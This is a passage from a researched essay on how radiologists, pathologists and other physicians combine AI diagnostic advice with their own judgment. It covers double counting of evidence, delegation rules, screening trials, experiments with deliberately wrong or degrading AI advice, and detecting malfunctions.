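Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, so $b$ is the weight on the AI's evidence and $d$ is the weight on the radiologist's own. For someone who updates perfectly, both weights are 1 and $L$ measures only what the AI adds to what that person already knows. If $b$ is smaller than $d$, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion, which is automation neglect. A separate error occurs if $L$ doesn't account for what the radiologist already knows. The radiologist then counts the shared information twice, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect.

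It is hard to measure what the AI adds, because nobody can observe what a radiologist noticed in an image. The researchers instead used the probabilities that each radiologist gave without AI help. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from both these probabilities and the AI's, which shows how much the AI's prediction should change the answer. They then compared versions of the formula in which radiologists did or did not allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's.

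The version with double counting fitted best, with $b = 0.26$ and $d = 0.88$, and statistical tests clearly rejected the alternatives. At a weight of 0.26, AI evidence that should multiply the odds by 4 multiplies them by only about 1.4. These weights give the following results for the example.

| | AI saw the same shadow | AI saw something new |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 50% | 80% |
| Double counting, with full weight on the AI | 80% | 80% |
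| Double counting, with the estimated weights | 59% | 59% |

With the estimated weights, the radiologist reports 59% in both situations, which is too high when the AI repeats what the radiologist already knows and too low when it adds new information. Training radiologists simply to trust the AI more would reduce the second error but increase the first.

Double counting can push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives 30% instead, and reads the image so well that 30% is the best possible answer. The radiologist, at 50%, should come down to 30%. But 30% is higher than the 20% at which everyone started, so taken alone it looks like evidence for the condition. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will therefore go above 50%. Consistent with this, when the AI's probability in the experiment was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' average answer,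 although correct updating would have lowered it.

Automation neglect cannot explain this, because if it were the only error and radiologists gave their own evidence its full weight, they would move in the right direction but not far enough, and AI help could only improve their decisions. Agarwal and colleagues further tested whether double counting was the explanation by sorting readings according to the effect it should have. In a quarter of readings, double counting would not exaggerate the AI's evidence, and AI help reduced the average distance from the panel's verdict by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 23% of readings, double counting would reverse the direction of the update, and the distance grew by 0.042. In the remaining half, it would exaggerate the evidence, and the distance grew by 0.032. Weighted by their shares, the gains and losses almost cancel.

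### How far the explanation holds

The formula may describe the radiologists' answers without describing how they think. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 Americans to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates. They revised their estimates most when the verdict contradicted a confident first answer.

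Grether's formula implies the opposite. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 4 raises a probability of 50% by 30 points but a probability of 5% by only 12. Two rival models, in which people shift part of the way towards a belief that agrees with the AI, predicted new answers better. However, this AI gave a verdict without a probability, and about half of the participants learned nothing about its accuracy. Radiologists who see probabilities from an AI they have studied may therefore behave differently. The finding that middling AI probabilities cause harm does not depend on the formula, because it comes from directly comparing readings with and without the AI.

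Both errors also appeared in an experiment on doctors that controlled the strength of the evidence. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors written descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the probability of infection, saw a test result, and estimated it again. The result was randomly assigned to come from either a dipstick urine test or a hypothetical AI tool with the same accuracy. The doctors changed their beliefs 41% less for the AI, and about a third barely reacted to it.

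The doctors also understood the dipstick better. With the typical accuracy that Huang and colleagues cite, a positive dipstick roughly doubles the odds of infection and a negative one divides them by three, so a negative result is stronger evidence. The doctors allowed for this difference when they read a dipstick. They reacted about correctly to positive AI results but too little to negative ones, so they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. Familiarity probably accounts for some of this, since doctors learn to interpret dipsticks in training.

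In another part of the experiment, doctors saw both the AI prediction and the dipstick result, and the researchers sometimes told them that the AI had already used the dipstick result. Doctors who were told this still changed their beliefs almost as much as when the two were independent, so warning them about the overlap seems to help little. Huang and colleagues suggest either combining all the test results into one AI prediction and hiding the separate results, or designing the AI to report only what the doctor does not already know. The first option would deprive doctors of information they are used to seeing, and the second requires the designer to know what the doctor knows.

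### Giving each case to one reader

If radiologists combine the AI's opinion with their own badly, a hospital might do better to keep the two separate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to delegate cases when checking for cloudy areas in the lungs. Their rule used the AI's probability to assign each case to the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with AI help. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. They inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a false alarm was typically about half as bad as a missed finding, which corresponds to acting on any probability above 33%.

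The best rule depends on what a missed finding costs. Below about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, because a radiologist's time costs more than the errors it prevents. As the cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51% of them, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The version of the rule with the fewest costly errors did better than having radiologists read everything and saved about half of their time.

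When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, its help improved the radiologists' answers, but the AI alone was better still. When it was unsure, the radiologists did better without it. The rule therefore rarely chooses a radiologist with AI help. It would have done so in many more cases if the radiologists had combined the AI's opinion with their own perfectly, so the result depends on how these radiologists used this AI and could change with training.

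The calculation treats each finding separately, but a radiologist reads the whole image. A hospital that automated the lungs and left the heart to a person would lose much of the saving. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment, but a radiologist who knew that the AI had kept the easy cases might look for disease more readily.

### Who gains from AI help

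About 48% of the radiologists in the experiment did better with AI help. If a hospital could tell in advance which of its radiologists would benefit, it could give the AI's predictions only to them.

A 2024 analysis of 140 of the radiologists looked for such signs across all 15 findings for which the AI gave a probability. It measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI help, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of AI help ranged from reducing a radiologist's average error by 1.4 points to increasing it by 1.3, which is enough to alter a radiologist's rank among colleagues.

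Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited, either separately or combined. When all three were combined, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09.

Skill without AI help seems to better predict who benefits from AI, since weak readers have more errors to correct. But a simple comparison of errors with and without AI can't confirm this, because weak readers would appear to gain more even if the AI were useless. Suppose all radiologists are equally good, with a true average error of 10 points, and the AI has no effect. On a limited set of cases, one radiologist may average an error of 13 and another 7 by luck. When they read again with the AI, their luck will not usually repeat, and both will average about 10. The first will seem to have gained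 3 points from the AI and the second to have lost 3, an effect called regression to the mean.

The mistake is using the same readings both to decide which radiologists are weak and as the baseline for measuring their improvement. Splitting the unaided cases into two sets fixes this. The first set measures skill, and the second provides the baseline for comparison with the AI-assisted readings. In the imaginary example, the radiologist who averaged 13 on the first set would average about 10 on the second and about 10 with the AI, so the false gain disappears.

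In the real data, when the same cases were used to measure both unaided error and benefit from AI, each extra point of error was associated with 0.31 points of extra benefit, a highly significant result. With separate cases, the relationship was not distinguishable from chance. When studies rank readers by their unaided scores and report that the weakest gained most, the finding may therefore reflect luck unless they used separate cases to rank readers and measure their gains.

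Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI also tended to be more accurate with it. Assisted readings by radiologists with the lowest unaided error on other cases were off by about 8 points on average, compared with about 15 for those with the highest. A hospital that wants the most accurate final readings should therefore still prefer its strongest readers, though it cannot assume that AI help will improve them.

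The AI's accuracy on a particular case mattered more than any of the radiologist's characteristics. When its probability was within 20 points of the panel's, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where it was more than 80 points off, their error grew by 17 points. Natural mistakes like these tend to occur on unusual images, so the images may account for some of the harm. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice can separate the effect of the advice from that of the image.

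### Knowing one's own accuracy

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists and found a possible sign, which the earlier analysis had not tested: whether radiologists know how accurate they are. Martin measured this calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy. To avoid regression to the mean, Martin assessed each radiologist's skill and calibration on cases other than the one used to measure improvement.

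Martin scored an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 50% as the panel's. Across all 15 findings, many of them rare, radiologists were right 90.1% of the time without the AI and 90.6% with it. When Martin considered accuracy alone, less accurate radiologists gained more, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. When Martin considered accuracy and calibration together, both mattered. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those less accurate by one standard deviation (a typical difference between radiologists) gained 0.69 percentage points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those better calibrated by one standard deviation gained 0.49 points more.

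This weakly supports choosing overseers who know their own limits. A gain of 0.49 points is about one more correct answer in 200. The link with calibration was not statistically significant among the 140 radiologists from the earlier analysis, or when Martin compared confidence with accuracy separately at different levels of confidence. The link is also an association, so training someone to be better calibrated might not increase their benefit from AI.

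The Danish experiment adds little that would help a hospital choose which doctors should act on AI forecasts. Doctors who used the AI tended to work in clinics that used more technology, but they otherwise resembled those who ignored it, including in their prescribing and measured quality of care.

Trainees may gain more from AI help than fully qualified radiologists do. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study from Singapore, found that AI help raised the accuracy of junior residents from 75.8% to 78.9% and that of senior residents from 76.1% to 80.4%. Fully qualified consultants went from 82.3% to 83.9%, a change that could be due to chance. The study grouped readers by rank, which does not depend on lucky or unlucky readings, so regression to the mean cannot explain the pattern. But the consultants' gain is uncertain enough that it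 may have been as large as the junior residents' gain.

Both results could be right, because the chest X-ray experiment involved only professional radiologists, whereas residents are still in training. AI may help people who are still learning, while years of practice after training may make little difference to how much it helps. Even with the AI, the residents were less accurate than the consultants were without it. If only one person can have the final say, these figures support choosing the consultant, regardless of who gains more from the AI.

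### Breast screening with newer systems

The X-ray experiment used an AI from 2019, and each radiologist read a limited number of cases. Later studies in hospitals use commercial systems on real patients, and the results from breast screening are much better.

One of these systems is close to delegation, in that the AI decides the cases in which it is confident and leaves the rest to the radiologist. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022) simulated this on past mammograms. The AI alone would have found 2.6 percentage points fewer of the cancers than the radiologist and raised more false alarms. When the AI decided only its confident cases, 63% of the total, the pair would have found 2.6 points more of the cancers than the radiologist alone and raised fewer false alarms.

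*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied a system of this kind among about 462,000 women in Germany, where two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI marks some examinations as clearly normal. If it classifies an examination as highly suspicious but the radiologist finds nothing, an alert appears after the radiologist has finished, showing the suspicious area and prompting a second look. The radiologist never sees intermediate probabilities, which did harm in the X-ray experiment.

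Screening with the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and used it more often on examinations it had labelled normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but the study was observational, so other differences between the examinations read with and without the AI could still have affected the results.

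According to the records, radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, or 48%. They called back 541 women after accepting these alerts, and 204 of them had cancer. Radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations for further discussion although the AI had labelled them normal. They called back 1,905 women from this group and found 20 cancers. They therefore called back fewer than three women for each cancer found through an alert, compared with 95 for each cancer found by overriding a "normal" label.

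Whether 20 cancers justify 1,905 callbacks depends on how one weighs the harms. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations the AI labelled normal, screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than without the AI, and callbacks would have been 15% lower. The records contain less information about the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected, because most women whose mammograms look normal have no further tests until the next screening round.

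The strongest evidence comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers counted cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, which is a better check on missed cases than a panel's opinion. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers between rounds were no more common with the AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

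These results show that a hospital can get better decisions from radiologists and AI together than from radiologists alone, but not that radiologists have learned to combine probabilities. The screening systems differed from the X-ray experiment in the AI, the disease and the way cases reached the radiologist, and any of these could account for the improvement. The Swedish trial, for example, both sent difficult cases to two readers and marked suspicious areas, so its results don't show how much each helped.

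Breast screening is also better studied than most of radiology. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a systematic review, covered 21 studies, of which 18 used past cases and only one was a randomized trial. Less experienced readers tended to gain the most, and none of the studies measured whether patients ended up healthier.

### Would a stronger AI help?

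A more accurate AI would not necessarily fix double counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically what happens when people treat an AI's evidence as independent of their own. The result depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has.

If the overlap is small, AI help always improves decisions. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse, because double counting does more harm than the AI's added information does good, while a stronger AI makes them better. If the overlap is large, people with AI help are never the best choice, and the organization should switch directly from people alone to the AI alone once the AI is good enough. In every case, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice if it keeps improving and people keep double counting.

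Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided it draws on the same sources. A better chest X-ray classifier would still use the same image as the radiologist. An AI that read the patient's past records could reduce the overlap by adding information the radiologist has no time to look up. Radiologists could also improve on an AI's results if they recognize its mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that people would not.

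Generative AI changes the task again by drafting the written report. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 11,980 X-rays that radiologists at a US hospital system read with such drafts. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient, which is a useful gain. The clinical accuracy of the reports did not change, so, as in the X-ray experiment, the AI did not make radiologists more accurate.

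### Five years of use in one hospital system

Radiologists might learn to combine their judgment with an AI's with more practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large US hospital system over five years of using an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, they disagreed with the AI on 30% of the scans it flagged as showing a clot. This rate fell to 12% by the second year and then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in only 2–3% of cases throughout.

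Radiologists still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the AI's flags and others accepting nearly all of them. Experience was not clearly related to how often they disagreed. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to reject a flag. The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Those who inspected about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags, compared with 81% for both those who inspected 8% and those who inspected 45%. So of two radiologists who override flags equally often, one may be ignoring the alerts and the other checking them closely.

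Patients' death rates stayed about the same after the AI arrived, although each radiologist read nearly twice as many of these scans per month. That is reassuring about the workload, but death rates are too coarse a measure to show who overrode the AI well. Follow-up scans are not much better for this purpose. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both found no clot in 54% of repeat scans within 30 days. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have dissolved.

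The fall in rejected flags also has two possible explanations. Radiologists may have learned from later tests that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell which happened, because radiologists would accept more flags in both cases. Only flags known to be wrong would show the difference, because radiologists who had learned from the tests would still reject them.

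## Physicians given wrong AI advice

Researchers often test whether physicians notice AI errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice. Physicians catch some of it and follow a good deal of the rest. Expertise usually helps protect them, but only partly, and it poorly predicts whether someone will notice that a whole system has stopped working.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large experiment. In 13 US states, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI help, three with predictions from an ordinary model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model.

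Without AI help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. As a rough estimate, a hospital would do better with no AI if more than about 20% of the AI's predictions were biased like this, because the gains and losses cancel when $2.9(1-x) = 11.3x$, where $x$ is the share of biased predictions.

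About half of the clinicians also saw images meant to explain the predictions. With these explanations, the gain from the ordinary model was 4.4 points instead of 2.9, but Jabbour and colleagues found that the explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased model.

Supporting material can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with help from a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 34% when it didn't. But physicians resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. The cited and uncited answers seem to have concerned different questions, so the citations may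 not explain the whole difference. Still, citations apparently made physicians more willing to accept any answer, which helped overall because the model was usually right.

### Specialists and non-specialists

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants were told it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

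The radiologists judged the advice better, rating inaccurate advice well below accurate advice, while the other physicians rated the two much more similarly. Radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not affect their diagnostic accuracy. Both groups did far worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, which improved performance by about 40% among radiologists and 38% among the others.

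About 28% of the radiologists got both of their wrong-advice cases wrong, and another 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Chance would produce similar shares even if the physicians within each group were equally good at catching wrong advice. Radiologists diagnosed about half of the wrong-advice cases correctly, and if each had an even chance on every case, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter would get both right. The same calculation for the other physicians gives 39% and 14%. Two cases per person are too few for a hospital to identify good overseers, and Gaube and colleagues found no personal characteristic that predicted who followed the wrong advice.

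*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience made a clearer difference. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
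|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least and most experienced readers were within three percentage points of each other in accuracy when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, though they still misread most of the mammograms. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would have seen almost no reason to prefer the more experienced readers.

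Some of the experts' advantage may come from knowing when the AI is right. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections with a simulated AI that was right 86% of the time. Students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely both to follow the AI when it was wrong and to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. They therefore needed better judgment about which advice to take, since a general warning to be sceptical would have helped only with the first kind of error.

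*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that experts may benefit less from AI help than non-experts do, though some results were mixed. Experts who gain little from AI may still be the safest people to rely on when it fails.

### Experienced pathologists who relied less on the AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied experience within one specialty. Twenty-eight pathology experts, just over half of them with more than 15 years in the field, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated again with an AI's figures beside the images. The AI was a working model with no planted errors. It was very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

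For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. AI help reduced their average error from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points under this time limit and from 13.6 to 11.7 without it. On average, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own first estimate.

The improvement did not extend to the decision that matters most to a patient, which is whether a sample has the minimum of 25% tumour cells that one kind of genetic test needs. In 67 of the 560 readings with AI help, experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The difference could be chance, and some experts would probably have switched on a second look without any AI. Harmful changes were no more common under the time limit, but the resulting estimates were less accurate, with an average error of 27.8 points compared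 with 19.4 without the limit.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The researchers measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice. It averaged about 0.5 and fell by 0.06 with each step up a scale of four experience levels. The difference between participants with under five years of experience and those with over 15 would be about 0.18, although only two participants had under five years.

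Relying less on an AI improves decisions only if a person mostly discounts its bad advice. In this experiment, the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's own first estimate in 297 readings and further away in 234. Someone who relied less on all of the AI's advice would have turned down good advice slightly more often than bad.

The experts as a group seemed to recognize when the AI's estimate was better than their own. They gave it a weight of 0.74 when it was better and 0.30 when it was worse. Part of this gap is probably regression to the mean, because an unusually bad first estimate would tend to move towards the truth, and so towards a better AI estimate, on any second reading. The weights are for the whole group, not broken down by experience, so they do not show that the veterans' independence made them more accurate. Rosbach and colleagues warn that this independence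 could also lead experienced people to underuse accurate advice.

### Physicians who had taken a course on AI

If experience in medicine only partly protects physicians from wrong AI advice, training in AI might help. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

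Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model, or ordinary medical references. Half, chosen at random, received error-free recommendations. The others received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence cited for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

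Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice included errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. The second group received flawed advice in only three of six cases, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average gap. It would be about 28 points if the errors did not lower scores on the other three cases. Consulting the AI was optional, and NEJM Clinician, a journal's summary service, reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

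The trial shows that the course did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. It cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give some in each group flawed advice and others accurate advice. If flawed advice lowered scores by 25 points among untrained physicians and 14 among trained ones, the course would have reduced the loss by 11 points. A 14-point drop in both groups would mean the course had not reduced it at all. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether physicians given flawed advice did worse than they would have on their own.

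### An AI that gets steadily worse

Physicians can reject many wrong outputs by judging each case on its own and still not notice that the system has broken down. To notice that, they have to compare its recent performance with its earlier performance.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. They read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had set its recommendations by hand to become less accurate with each block of ten sounds. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of a malfunction. The paper calls the participants physicians, but 18 were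 final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

| Recordings | Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of participants with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Higher than the AI, lower than unaided |
| 21–30 | 50% | Higher than the AI, lower than unaided |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58% |

While the AI was working well, the participants made its results worse. For accuracy to fall from 90% to 81%, they must have rejected at least 9% of its correct recommendations, even if they caught none of its errors. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, they rejected 58%. This helped, but they would have been more accurate without the AI.

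Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, a small drop for a tool that had gone from nearly always right to always wrong. Results were similar after the researchers adjusted for work experience and self-rated skill, but with only 11 experienced doctors, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

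### Judging before seeing the AI

Half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think a case through before they can rely on advice, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help.

Judging first did not improve accuracy. In the last block, participants who judged first ended up 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI first. The 13-point difference in that block alone could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit under these conditions unlikely.

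Those who judged first lost accuracy by following the AI's wrong advice, since their unaided answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so its advice differed from theirs only when they were right, and every switch to its answer replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Their confidence in their unaided answers had nevertheless been falling. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people blamed themselves for the growing disagreement because the AI was advertised as 96% accurate.

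Evidence from other tasks is more favourable to judging first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both physicians and lay people deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. However, deferring more is harmful only when the advice is bad. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI help improved diagnosis whether it came as a first or a second opinion. Asking physicians to judge first may still be worthwhile because it records what they thought and perhaps keeps their skills in use, but it does not ensure that they will stand by a correct answer.

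### Why a decline is hard to see

The participants never learned the correct answers, so their main clue was how often they disagreed with the AI. Suppose a physician is right with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $a$, their errors are unrelated, and there are two possible answers. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability

$$h(1-a) + a(1-h).$$

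A physician who is right 80% of the time would disagree with a 90% accurate AI in 26% of cases. Disagreement rises to 44% if the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, to 50% at 50% accuracy, and to 80% at zero. In ten cases, that is roughly three, four, five and eight disagreements, respectively. A physician could easily attribute the smaller increases to a run of hard cases. Eight disagreements in ten would be harder to explain that way, but a physician who has begun to doubt their own judgment could still misread them.

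When the AI's accuracy falls by one percentage point, the rate at which a physician disagrees with it rises by $2h-1$ points, where $h$ is the physician's own accuracy. The increase is 0.6 points for a physician who is right 80% of the time and zero for one who is guessing. Diagnostic skill therefore makes it possible to notice that the AI is failing, although skilled physicians often don't.

Real declines may be much smaller than the one in the experiment. If an AI's accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, the same physician would disagree with it in 26% of cases instead of 23%. Even if the physician kept an exact count of disagreements, they would need about 1,600 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. A hospital that pooled the disagreements of all its physicians would detect it much sooner. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers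 are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can track results across many patients.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Physicians at work find out how some of their patients fare, and those outcomes could show them that an AI is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 people, recruited online, who said they worked as doctors. Each participant saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

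The classification was meaningless, since the drug worked equally well in both groups. It was moderately effective in the first experiment and had no effect in the second. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate without the drug | 20% | 70% |
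| Share of "high sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

Participants rated a useless drug almost as highly as one that raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. In both experiments, 70% of treated patients recovered, and participants seem to have judged the drug by these patients without comparing them with the untreated ones.

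Following the AI also produced evidence that appeared to support it. In the first experiment, participants gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. Anyone who compared only these rates would have thought the AI was right. Participants also left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. In the second experiment, recovery rates could not have misled participants in this way, because the rate was 70% in both groups whatever they did.

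Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have had good reason to follow the AI. Physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these participants knew nothing about the disease and had no warning that the AI might be unreliable. It was therefore sensible to start by giving more of the drug to the patients it supposedly suited. This defence is stronger for the treatment decisions than for the final ratings, in which participants judged what the drug had done for patients whose outcomes they had just seen.

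The mistake may have little to do with AI in particular, and a label from a respected colleague might have misled the physicians just as much. Members of the public made the same mistake in an earlier study by the same researchers. Neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of the classification clearly affected how often they used the drug.

### How often deployed systems are wrong

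In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Its advice was wrong in a quarter of the cases in the comparison of radiologists with other physicians, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the heart sounds. By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. With the AI, readers corrected a wrong diagnosis 477 times and abandoned a correct one 32 times. In 12 of those 32 cases, the reader had adopted the AI's wrong prediction.

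Defenders of the experiments can reply that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Schlicker and colleagues note that staying vigilant is especially hard after a system has performed flawlessly. The face-recognition reviewers described earlier also missed more false matches at the setting where false matches were rarest.

Physicians can catch a smaller share of an AI's errors when those errors are rare and still miss fewer in total. Suppose an AI is wrong in 500 of 1,000 cases and physicians catch 58% of its errors. They will miss 210. If the AI is wrong in only 20 cases and the catch rate halves to 29%, they will miss about 14. Even if they caught none, they would miss only 20, so less vigilance cannot make the rare errors do as much total harm as the common ones. However, at the 29% catch rate, physicians prevent only about six errors, and wrongly rejecting six of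 the AI's 980 correct answers would cancel out that benefit.

Experiments with many planted errors therefore exaggerate the harm that wrong advice does in ordinary use, and may exaggerate how many errors an overseer would catch. They are a better guide to what happens when a system fails, for example after a software fault or a change in the patient population. Overseers can contribute most during such failures, but the heart-sound experiment suggests that many would not recognize them.

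### An AI that checks the clinician

A trial in Kenya tested a different division of labour with real patients. A language-model tool called AI Consult read clinicians' notes during a visit and flagged possible mistakes, and the clinicians chose which suggestions to adopt. According to ReachMD, a medical education outlet, the trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do.

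One of them, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that an infant with an unusual heart sound "would have just gone home" if the tool had not prompted a referral to a specialist. The specialist confirmed a heart defect.

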